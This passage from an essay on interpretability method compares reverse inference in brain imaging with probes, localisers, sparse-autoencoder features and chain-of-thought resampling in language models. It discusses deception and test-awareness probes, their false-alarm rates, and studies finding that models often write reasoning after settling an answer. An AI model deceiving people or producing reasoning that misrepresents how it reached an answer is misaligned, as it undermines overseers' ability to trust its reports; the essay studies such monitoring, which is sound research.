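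They therefore added the two missing combinations, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. In three models, activity at the last token of the request grouped these cases mainly by harmfulness. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, it grouped them mainly by whether the model refused, though in one model only in the later layers.

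The original contrast would have picked out both the first grouping, which follows the input, and the second, which follows the behaviour, without giving a reason to distinguish them. Mixed cases improve on that contrast, but they are not an intervention on refusal, because the researchers had to collect requests that the model happened to misjudge. A harmless request that a model refuses may well share vocabulary with harmful ones.

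### Whether steering stays within the normal range

Researchers often test whether activity evoked by a prompt makes a difference by producing similar activity artificially. In steering, they add a vector to a model's activations and observe what it writes. The result is evidence about the evoked activity only if the artificial and evoked activity meet Craver and colleagues' Matching condition, which requires them to be of the same kind and overlap in range.

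*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a test that makes the question precise. It uses GPT-2 small and pairs of two-name prompts that differ only in which name plays which part. The intervention swaps the activity of two name movers between the prompts, at doses k of ¼, ½, ¾, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose that a head's activity is a on one prompt and a′ on the other, and that a dose of k replaces a with a + k(a′ − a). If m is the midpoint of the two and d is half of a − a′, then a = m + d, a′ = m − d, and the result of the swap is

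m + (1 − 2k)d.

The factor 1 − 2k is 1 when the experimenter does nothing, 0 at a dose of ½ and −1 at a dose of 1, where the head has the activity the other prompt evokes. At a dose of 2 it is −3, and at 4 it is −7. Doses above 1 therefore push the head's activity beyond what either prompt produces. We may still learn about the model's wiring from them, as we can learn about a nerve by stimulating it electrically, but they are poor evidence about what the head contributes on ordinary prompts.

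Staying between the two values does not guarantee a match either, because an activation is a long list of numbers. Suppose a head produces (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John". Each number in the midpoint, (½, ½), is within its normal range, but there may be no prompt on which the head produces both together. Replacing a head's activity with an average carries the same risk. Craver and colleagues wrote Matching with quantities like firing rates in mind, and for lists of numbers it has to apply to the whole combination.

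Copying a head's activity unchanged from another prompt, as He and colleagues did, avoids the problem for that head, since a real prompt produced exactly that activity. The problem remains for the network as a whole, because the copied heads work alongside others that are still responding to the original prompt, and there may be no ordinary prompt that produces that combination.

Some evidence suggests that models can detect the difference. Other experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness* added the vector for a word to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably name the word. If injecting the vector for "bread" produced activity just like that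 evoked by a prompt about bread, we would expect the model to report "bread" more easily than the injection.

The evidence is indirect. Another possible explanation is that activity related to bread is normal in itself and stands out only because nothing in the conversation concerns bread. The effect also depends on how the researchers ask. When they asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one. Just 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested awareness of the injected word.

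A direct check would compare the injected activity with the activity that prompts evoke at the same layer and position. The instructed-thinking experiment provides a standard for this comparison, because it measures how far an instruction alone can move a model's activity towards the vector for a word. An injection that moves the activity no further than that meets the range requirement in that direction, but the rest of the activation could still be unlike anything a prompt would produce.

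## Inferring a process from the activity a task evokes

Once researchers know which parts respond to a task, they often treat activity in those parts as a sign of the process the task involves. If a patch of cortex is usually active when people read sentences, activity there in a new experiment may suggest that people were processing language, even if nobody gave them anything to read. This inference runs from activity to process, the reverse of a top-down experiment, and it can be much weaker.

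Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, express the two directions of inference as probabilities. In forward inference, a researcher brings about a process and estimates P(activity | process), or how often a part is active when the process occurs. In reverse inference, the researcher observes the activity and estimates P(process | activity). They quote Tal Yarkoni's example of how much the two probabilities can differ. Suppose that difficult working-memory tasks activate a region of the prefrontal cortex 80 per cent of the time. If recognising faces from memory, feeling pain and reading other people's emotions activate it just as often, we learn almost nothing from its activity about which of these processes was occurring.

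### Subtracting one task from another

Even forward inference is somewhat indirect, because researchers cannot make a person carry out only one mental process. Someone who reads a sentence in a scanner is also seeing, paying attention and keeping still. Researchers therefore use what *Comprehensive decoding of mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* calls a subtractive logic. They measure local differences in the brain's oxygen supply between a target condition, which includes the process of interest, and a control condition, which is meant to leave it out. The test that Fedorenko and colleagues devised uses this logic to compare responses to sentences and made-up words.

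Let r be a region's activity in the control condition. In the target condition its activity is r + p + c, where p is what the added process contributes and c is any change that adding it makes to everything else the person is doing. Subtraction gives

(r + p + c) − r = p + c,

which equals p only if c is zero. Neuroscientists call this the assumption of pure insertion: one can add a process to a task without altering the rest. Calzavarini and Cevolani note that it has attracted intense criticism. It could easily fail in the language test. People might pay closer attention to sentences that mean something, or work harder at sounding out words they have never seen, and the subtraction would attribute either difference to language.

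Pure insertion can also fail in a neural network, even though the weights stay fixed. Suppose a unit's output is max(0, x + z − 1), where x is 1 if the prompt contains a question and z is 1 if it contains a name. The output is 0 for a question alone and 1 for a question with a name. Subtracting the first output from the second gives the name a contribution of 1, yet a name without a question produces 0. The unit responds only to the combination, and a researcher would have to run all four kinds of prompt to find that out.

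### Broca's area and Bayes' rule

In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference. His paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* describes an experiment in which people could punish others who had cheated them in an economic game. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, which other studies had linked to reward, and the experimenters inferred that people found it rewarding to punish cheats. As a deduction, this reverse inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It would be valid only if the region were active when, and only when, something was rewarding. Poldrack thinks such an inference can still provide evidence, and he set out to measure how much.

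His test case was the inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to language processing. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons that reported activation inside a cube 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activation in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
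| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was therefore active in 166/869, or 19.1 per cent, of the language comparisons and 199/2,353, or 8.5 per cent, of the others. Let L be the engagement of language processing and A activation in the region. Bayes' rule says that

P(L | A) = P(A | L)P(L) / [P(A | L)P(L) + P(A | not L)P(not L)].

If language processing was as likely as not before anyone looked at the scan, P(L) is 0.5 and

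P(L | A) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69.

Calzavarini and Cevolani report this result as 0.65, but the counts give Poldrack's figure of 0.69. The activation multiplies the odds by 0.191/0.085, or about 2.3. This multiplier is the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

A prior of 0.5 is also usually too high, because researchers mostly resort to reverse inference when they did not design the task to involve the process. From a prior of 0.2, the same activation raises the probability only to 0.36. The absence of activation is even less informative, lowering a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47, because four fifths of the language comparisons had no reported activation in the cube. This is partly because the cube is small and a comparison could activate cortex just outside it.

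Enlarging the region weakens the inference. Poldrack found a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide, since a larger region includes more tissue that responds to other things. The region often equated with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube. The database's categories are also coarse. "Language" covers everything from recognising letters to working out syntax, so even a confident inference to language would not show which of these processes had occurred.

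Poldrack draws the reasoning as a graph, with arrows from tasks to mental processes and from processes to brain activation. The arrows stand for conditional probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives 0.69 whether language processing causes the activity, consists partly of it or merely tends to accompany it. A reverse inference can therefore succeed without any causation from a whole to its parts. If the neural activity is part of the process, reading the arrow from process to activation as causal would make every brain scan a case of downward causation. Craver and Bechtel can instead interpret this arrow as a constitutive relation followed by a causal one, in which neural activity is part of the processing and changes the blood oxygen that the scanner detects.

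### Attempts to strengthen the inference

The philosopher Edouard Machery would do without the prior. Instead of asking how probable a process is, he compares how well two processes predict the activity:

P(activity | process 1) / P(activity | process 2).

In Yarkoni's example, the ratio for working memory and recognition memory is 1, so the activity favours neither. If some other process activated the region only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio for working memory against that process would be 8. Comparing two processes in this way also avoids a weakness in Poldrack's figure of 8.5 per cent, which averages over whatever else researchers happened to study. If BrainMap had contained more studies of music, the figure might have been quite different.

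A ratio of 8 supports working memory only relative to one rival, though. Both may be improbable, and a third process may be the right answer. The method suits an experiment that compares two theories. Henson (2006) is also interested in such experiments, but he uses "forward inference" in a different sense, to mean telling theories apart by qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain.

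Florian Hutzler proposes calculating the probabilities within a single task. A region may respond to both music and grammar, but its response to music does not weaken an inference about people who are reading in silence. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepts the analysis and adds that he never regarded reverse inference as wholly fallacious. He objects that researchers almost always use it instead for tasks where they do not know what to expect, so they have no earlier data from similar tasks to condition on. Hutzler's proposal is more useful as advice about design, because a researcher who plans to rely on a reverse inference can first run versions of the same task known to include or omit the process.

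A researcher may remember several studies in which a region responded to reward, but not the many in which it responded to something else. Large databases help with this problem by supplying the base rates of activation needed for the calculation, which Poldrack observed in 2011 had until recently been hard to obtain. NeuroSynth, which Yarkoni and colleagues launched that year, extracts these rates automatically. It searches the text of published papers for terms that occur more than once in a thousand words and matches them with the locations of the activations that the papers report. It covered more than 14,000 papers by the time Calzavarini and Cevolani wrote.

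In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that many kinds of task activate, is selective for pain. Yarkoni objected that they had relied largely on comparing pain with three other groups of terms, so pain might only be the best of four poor candidates. He also objected that they had compared z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence for an association, instead of the probabilities themselves.

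Base rates were also a problem here. Pain appears in about 3.5 per cent of the studies and memory in 16 per cent, but NeuroSynth gives every term a prior of 0.5 so that users can compare them. If, for illustration, activity in the region were three times as likely in studies of pain as in others, a prior of 0.5 would give a 0.75 probability of pain, while a prior of 0.035 would give about 0.10. Neither prior is right for every experiment, since the share of papers that mention pain is not the probability that a particular volunteer felt any. Both are far too low when the experimenter is pressing something hot against the volunteer's arm.

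Other researchers train a computer program, called a decoder, to recognise a process from activity across the whole brain rather than in a single region. A pattern of activity can be much more selective for a process than any region in it. But *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reports that most decoders choose from a small set of states or tasks, and that there is little evidence that they stay accurate with new laboratories, experimental designs and groups of people. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of a pattern recorded while people report feeling anxious. Finding that pattern in someone else shows that they are anxious only if other mental states do not produce it too. A decoder trained to separate anxiety from calm may mistake excitement for anxiety if its training data did not include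 excitement.

Calzavarini and Cevolani suggest that much of the dispute conflates two forms of reverse inference. Researchers using the strong form accept the best available explanation of the activity, while those using the weak form only select a hypothesis worth testing. A Bayes factor of 2.3 is a poor reason to believe that language processing occurred, but it may be an excellent reason to test for it experimentally.

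### Language units in a language model

Neuroscientists locate brain regions by their responses partly because anatomy is a poor guide. *Divide and Conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) explains that researchers can find the amygdala or the hippocampus on an anatomical scan of each person, but most areas of the cortex have no such clear markers. A functional localiser finds these areas with a short standard test. The same method is attractive for neural networks because knowing a unit's exact address doesn't tell researchers what the unit does.

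AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the language localiser from brain research to 18 language models. Each model received 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. The team used a t-test to compare the size of activity in the two conditions for each unit in every layer's output, and kept the units with the strongest result in favour of sentences. They then set these units to zero in ten models and measured performance on three sets of language tests.

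Removing 0.125 per cent of the units, or about 164 of the 131,072 in a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units each, caused a large drop. The average change was 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.1 when the same number of units were removed at random. With 1 per cent of the units removed, models that had completed "The quick brown fox" in the usual way produced strings of nonsense, while removing 1 per cent at random usually left the sentence intact.

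These results support the claim that the localised units contribute to language performance, but they do not show that activity in those units is a good sign of language processing. In the small network from the discussion of prompt contrasts, ablation would identify C as important and B as irrelevant. But C never changes and B always matches the input, so someone could infer the input from B but not from C.

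AlKhamissi and colleagues' evidence for selectivity comes from recordings. The language units responded more to sentences than to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and more to natural language than to arithmetic or computer code. Ablation could not have supplied this evidence, because a model without its language units could no longer understand the questions and so failed every task the researchers could give it in words. People with damage to the brain's language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic or work out what someone else believes.

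*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also challenges the ablation result. Setting a unit to zero can push a model's activity outside its normal range and harm its performance, regardless of what the unit normally does. The localiser may have selected outlier neurons, whose activity is unusually extreme, and a random sample would contain few of these. If so, removing the selected units could do more harm than removing random ones even if the selected units had no special role in the task. A fairer control would remove other units whose usual activity is similar in size.

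Localisers for other processes have given less consistent results. One for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, compares ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds of story involve a false representation, but only in the first is it a person's belief. Another localiser, for demanding thought, compares hard and easy arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing the units these localisers selected did specific damage in only some models.

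*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Removing the 1 per cent of units that a localiser ranked highest did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random units or those it ranked lowest. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more harm than removing the highest-ranked. On all three tests of false belief, removing the units selected with arithmetic did more harm than removing those selected with stories about beliefs.

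*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results from ablations in 20 models. It used several different localisers for theory of mind and concludes that the units they selected generally did contribute to pragmatic tasks, which require working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Its larger and more varied set of stimuli may explain some of the difference, since with only ten stories of each kind, the kinds can easily differ in wording by accident.

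That success complicates reverse inference, though, because if the same units serve both theory of mind and pragmatic understanding, activity in them does not show which process was occurring. The same problem arises with grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* identifies the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. The units were consistent across sentences and contributed to performance, so the forward inference was sound. But different types of agreement shared units, so activity in those units could show that the model was handling some type of agreement, but not which type.

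### Labels for learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, with a penalty for using many of them at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all lists of numbers a layer could produce. Training produces features without labels, so researchers commonly label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common.

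Labeling a feature from its top texts at least estimates a probability in the direction that reverse inference requires, P(text of kind K | feature strongly active). But it ignores weaker activations, which may occur on quite different texts, and it depends on the collection of texts. In a collection of worked mathematics problems, almost any feature's top texts will contain reasoning. The label also describes the text, whereas researchers often want to know about a process in the model. A feature that detects the word "therefore" will have top texts full of arguments, whether or not it helps the model to argue.

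Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They used six language models to compare passages of step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text, and in each setting kept the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text. For the main models, the average effect size of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043.

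Even differences of that size are weak indicators. If a feature's activity had the same bell-shaped spread on both kinds of text, with an effect size of 1.043, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would flag about 70 per cent of the reasoning passages and 30 per cent of the others. The Bayes factor would be 2.3, the same as for Broca's area. This figure is only a rough guide, because real features are inactive on most tokens and so their activity is not bell-shaped. Some of the features were also much better indicators than the average.

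Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the web text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidate features more active, though some of the effects were quite small. In the main models, between 23 and 66 per cent of the candidates showed a large effect. Adding a few words typical of reasoning to text that contained none was enough to make many of these features more active.

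The team used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test the features that passed. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini guessed what the feature was detecting, wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased passages of reasoning to try to stop them from activating it. None of the 248 features tested met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

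The training penalty may be part of the reason. Ma and colleagues give a mathematical argument, which a simple case illustrates. Suppose that a cue such as the word "wait" contributes 1 unit of activity along a single direction, while the reasoning itself contributes 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The squared contributions sum to 1 in both cases. A common form of the penalty reduces every feature by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue keeps 0.8 and all 100 reasoning contributions fall to zero. The autoencoder then has a feature for "wait" and none for reasoning, despite their equal totals.

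The test is strict, however. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast would fail it, yet the alarm is still good evidence of a fire. A reverse inference depends on how often counterexamples occur in ordinary text, and a determined search for them shows only that they exist. The injection results provide a stronger objection to these features, because people often write "wait" and "let me think" without reasoning about anything.

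Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the features to see whether the model would reason better. Accuracy on a mathematics test stayed at 26.7 per cent with one feature and fell to 20 and 10 per cent with the others. But they added twice the feature's greatest recorded activation, so the experiment is weak evidence about what the features do in normal use. The team treat it as supplementary. They also limit their conclusions to single features selected by contrast, and acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features. They advise treating a contrast as a source of hypotheses, which is the weak form of reverse inference that Calzavarini and Cevolani describe.

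### Probes for rare processes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect, for example, deception or awareness of being tested. To build a deception probe, they record activations on examples labelled deceptive or honest and find a direction that separates the two sets. The probe can then score any new text. As with any contrast, the two sets may differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. For example, prompts from safety tests tend to be tidy and self-contained, so a probe for test awareness may respond to tidiness.

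Suppose that a deception probe has no such fault. It is active in 80 per cent of the contexts in which a model is deceptive and in 2 per cent of the others. Its Bayes factor is 40, far beyond what counts as strong evidence and much better than Broca's area. Suppose also that the model is deceptive in 1 per cent of contexts. Then

P(deceptive | active) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.29.

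The model would be deceptive in 100 of 10,000 contexts, and the probe would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 198 of the other 9,900, so about seven in ten flags would be false. The probe would still be useful, because someone who reads the flagged contexts would find deception 29 times as often as someone who reads contexts at random. But a single flag would not be enough to conclude that the model was being deceptive in that context.

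The person who built the probe may well get a different impression. If half of the examples in the test set are deceptive, as is convenient for measuring accuracy, 98 per cent of the alarms will be correct. The difference comes entirely from the mix of cases. In use, catching all 100 deceptive contexts would raise the probability that an alarm is correct only from 29 to 34 per cent, whereas reducing the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise it to 80 per cent. Adding a second probe with the same error rates would raise it to 94 per cent when both were active, provided that their mistakes were independent, which they probably would not be if both probes were trained on the same examples.

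### What is easier to measure in a network

Some of these quantities are far easier to obtain for a language model than for a brain. Poldrack had to rely on the experiments that researchers had chosen to run and publish when estimating how often Broca's area is active without language. A researcher studying a language model can run it on a million ordinary texts and count how often a feature is active. They can choose texts like those the model will process in use, which follows Hutzler's restriction to a known setting, and write more texts for any category that has too few. They can also alter a component and rerun the same text, a bottom-up check that is seldom possible in people.

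But estimating P(active | no deception) takes more than a count of how often the feature is active. The researcher also has to sort the million texts by whether the model was deceptive on them. Sorting is easy for the language localiser, because anyone can tell a sentence from a string of made-up words. It is harder for deception, because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake, depending on what the model represented as true. If the researcher uses the probe to decide, the reasoning is circular. Instructing a model to lie provides labelled examples, but the activity behind an instructed lie may differ from that behind an uninstructed one.

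Test awareness is even harder to label. Every prompt in a safety evaluation is a test, so a probe can classify every prompt correctly without showing that the model recognized it as a test. In the experiment where Claude models copied a sentence while thinking about aquariums, the recorded activity was also the only sign of that thinking.

Neuroscientists have faced this problem since they began scanning people, and Poldrack recommends looking for evidence in behaviour. He cites a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that certain moral dilemmas engage the emotions. They also found that people who approved of something like pushing a man off a bridge to save several others took longer to answer than people who disapproved. For less personal dilemmas, those who disapproved took longer. The delay suggested an emotional conflict independently of the scans.

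A similar comparison is possible with a language model. If the model answers a question correctly when nothing is at stake, and falsely only when a false answer would earn it a reward, the false answer is less likely to be a simple mistake. Researchers can use this comparison to label some cases of deception without the probe, but only when they already know the correct answer and can vary what the model stands to gain.

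## Generated text as a later cause of a model's internal activity

When a language model has written half a proof, that half becomes part of its input for the next step, and its attention heads respond to it. This looks like a better case of downward causation than a prompt contrast, because the model's own writing changes the heads' activity.

### The loop unrolled in time

Let xₜ be the token at position t and aₜ all the activations that the model computes at that position. Attention heads draw on the current position and the ones before it, so

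aₜ = f(xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where the weights fix f. From aₜ the model computes its next-token probabilities, and the sampling procedure uses these and a random number uₜ to pick xₜ₊₁. With a date on each step, the loop becomes a line:

xₜ → aₜ → probabilities → xₜ₊₁ → aₜ₊₁ → probabilities → xₜ₊₂ → …

The full graph also has arrows from each random number to the token it helps determine, and from each aₜ directly to the activations at later positions, because attention heads at those positions use aₜ.

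The model computes aₜ, then generates the token xₜ₊₁, then computes aₜ₊₁, so each cause precedes its effect. The token is also not part of the activity it affects. Therefore, neither Kim's circle nor the requirement that causes be distinct from their effects counts against the claim that generated text changes a model's internal activity.

Sampling provides the intervention needed to test that claim. If a researcher runs a model many times on the same text, the activations and probabilities are the same each time, but different random numbers pick different next tokens. Since the random number can affect aₜ₊₁ only through the token, any difference in aₜ₊₁ between the runs must be due to the token. Woodward allows natural processes to count as interventions, so ordinary sampling provides one at every step.

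*CausalFlip* (2026) describes the same dependence when it treats a model's output as reasoning tokens followed by answer tokens, each with a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. It also calls written reasoning "essentially correlational instead of causal", meaning that models rely on associations between words rather than on the causal structure of the problem they are solving. This is compatible with the arrows above, because a token generated from a shallow association still affects what the model computes next.

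### The whole proof or an earlier part of it

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token proof, and we want to explain what one attention head does at position 500. Writing the whole proof cannot be the cause, because it includes the head's activity at position 500. But the first 500 tokens are in place before the model computes that activity, so writing them can be a cause.

This fits Krickel's account of how an earlier stage of a behaviour can affect a component later. She adds that changing the component need only change at least one stage of the behaviour, and that only one stage or more need change the component. A single head can meet both conditions within a few tokens. If a researcher changes its activity at position 400, the model may pick a different token 401, which will usually change what the same head does at position 401. Krickel would call the first step upward causation and the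 second downward causation.

Craver and Bechtel can describe the same steps without interlevel causes. The head's activity helps cause a token, the token helps cause the head's next activity, and all are part of writing the proof. On their definition of levels, the token is not at a higher level than the head, because the head's activity is not a component of the token.

Producing a token takes roughly the whole network, but this doesn't mean the token carries the influence of the whole, because an effect of the whole network is not the same as the network's behaviour. The effect is also very small. In a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits of information, while the activations that produced it consist of many thousands of numbers.

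### When somebody else types the token

The formula for aₜ mentions earlier activations, but we can eliminate them. At the first position, a₁ = f(x₁). At the second, a₂ = f(x₂, a₁) = f(x₂, f(x₁)). Continuing in this way, we get

aₜ = g(x₁, …, xₜ)

for some function g that depends only on the weights. Who wrote each token does not appear in g. If a user types the token that the model would have picked, in the same place, the later activations will be the same, apart from rounding errors.

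"In the same place" matters because a chat model's input includes markers that show whose turn it is. A sentence typed in the user's turn has different markers around it than the same sentence in the model's turn, so the whole sequence differs. A true substitution requires putting the token inside the model's turn, which some developers allow users to do and call prefilling.

Once the text is fixed, who wrote it makes no further difference to the model's later activity, so in Woodward's terms authorship is conditionally irrelevant to that activity. The model's earlier writing can still be a cause of it, just as a person who throws a stone through a window breaks the window, even though a stone of the same weight and speed would have broken it whoever threw it. But the argument does rule out any extra influence, beyond that of the text, that the model's behaviour would have on its parts because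 the behaviour is the model's own.

To save time, models store some of their results from earlier positions in a cache and reuse them. This creates a physical route from aₜ to aₜ₊₁ that doesn't pass through the sampled token, and it can carry far more than 17 bits, including how probable the model made the words it did not pick. But the model would compute the same results again from the same text. Deleting the cache and rerunning the model would change nothing, and the cache would hold the same numbers if a user had typed the text from the start. Cached activations still cause later activity, but the text determines what they are unless someone tampers with them.

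### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured one effect of a model's earlier output on its later performance. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first set of tests, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

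A model is more likely to make a mistake on a longer task even if its reliability never changes. If the chance of getting a turn right is always p, the chance of getting t turns in a row right is pᵗ. For p = 0.99, this falls below half at 69 turns. But Sinha and colleagues found that p itself fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall was not just due to earlier mistakes making later totals wrong.

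The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate these, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Both mattered. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the proportion of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too did worse when the history contained errors.

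The team call this self-conditioning, though the experimenters had inserted the misleading mistakes into the models' turns. The result is therefore an instance of the substitution argument, since text presented as a model's earlier output affected its later activity even though the model had not produced it. Mistakes in the user's turns might have a different effect, because the markers around them would differ.

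Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read this reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers. The graph still has arrows from those answers to the later activations, but an arrow means only that an effect is possible, and here it was too small to lower accuracy. For models without such reasoning, showing only the most recent turns also improved accuracy. This is consistent with the earlier errors having lowered it, but the shorter text could also explain the improvement.

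### Resampling one sentence

Whereas the artificial histories changed many answers at once, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of a single sentence of written reasoning. They tested a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

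To test a sentence S, they let the model continue 100 times from just after S and 100 times from just before it. In the second set the model wrote some other sentence T in place of S, and they kept only the runs in which T differed enough in meaning. Let p be the distribution of final answers with S in place and q the distribution with a different sentence. The importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

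D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(answer) · ln[q(answer) / p(answer)].

Suppose, in an invented example, that the model gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time after S and 40 per cent of the time after a replacement, and that its wrong answer is always the same. The importance of S is then 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38. If S made no difference, its importance would be 0.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has three digits, not four. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer, 19. Its chance of success rose sharply at that sentence. Researchers miss this rise if they stop the model there and make it answer immediately, as some earlier studies did,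 because the sentence works by changing what the model writes next.

Across the problems, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt had more influence than sentences that contained calculations. A calculation may be essential to the answer and still score low on influence, because an earlier plan has made it almost inevitable. If the researcher removes the calculation, the model does it anyway a few lines later.

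*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this difficulty. It notes that replacing a sentence once underestimates its influence, because the idea often reappears later, and it proposes measuring what happens when the idea is absent from all of the reasoning. The rest of the reasoning can compensate for a single removal, as one kidney can compensate for the loss of the other.

Another advantage of resampling is that the model's activations stay within their normal range, as Craver and colleagues' Matching condition requires, because the model itself writes the replacement. Strictly, the experiment shows only that text affects later text. But a sentence can affect what the model writes later only through the model's activations, so an effect on later text implies an effect on those activations.

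Bogdan and colleagues also tested this internal route by preventing all later positions from attending to a chosen sentence and measuring how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, although the average correlation was only 0.20. Blocking attention isolates a sentence's direct effects, while resampling also includes the indirect ones. The team acknowledge that blocking attention may push the model into states that no ordinary text would produce.

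### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

An influential sentence is one thing, but a model might also settle on an answer early and then write reasoning to fit it. In that case the reasoning and the answer would share a cause, like the barometer's reading and the storm:

activity evoked by the prompt → written reasoning → answer

activity evoked by the prompt → answer

In every transformer, the prompt can influence later positions both directly, through its cached activations, and indirectly, through the generated reasoning. The question is how much of the influence occurs through each route.

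Some recent results point to the route that bypasses the text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. A simple probe could decode the decision from the model's activations before the model began its reply, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the direction of the decision changed the choice in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

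This shows that early activity affects the decision, but the written reasoning may affect it too. Steering changes the text as well as the choice, so the new text might have helped cause the new choice. Researchers could separate the effect of the text from that of the early activity by holding the text fixed while steering, or by changing only the text.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the second approach. For each model and set of questions, the researchers replaced the reasoning that preceded 50 correct answers with either an ellipsis or a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. An answer that stayed the same after both changes did not depend on the reasoning. The researchers conclude that models often reason after the fact on the tasks tested.

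Other experiments have found that the text does affect what the model does later. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) examines a model that reasons in words about where a vehicle should go. Replacing the reasoning changed the decisions that followed it. Because the model might only have been copying words such as "right" from the inserted text, the researchers also tested it with reasoning that was plausible but wrong. Whether the model copies is important for judging whether it reasons, but it matters less here because a copied word is still an earlier output that changes later activity.

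*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) may explain why the results differ. It describes experiments that corrupt one step of the reasoning, cut off everything after it and force the model to continue from there. The paper reports that the causal role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. It also distinguishes between predicting an answer from the reasoning, which can be easy, and controlling the answer by changing the reasoning, which is much less reliable.

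Even reasoning that has no effect on the answer changes the model's activations, because different tokens produce different activations at their own positions. Such reasoning is like part B in the three-part network, which responded to the input without affecting the output. The dispute over whether written reasoning is faithful is therefore about how far the text's effects reach, not whether the text changes the model's internal activity.

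### Disowning a word

The substitution argument assumes that nobody changes the activations directly, which does not hold in an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researchers showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but they prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". They then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, and models typically said it was an accident.

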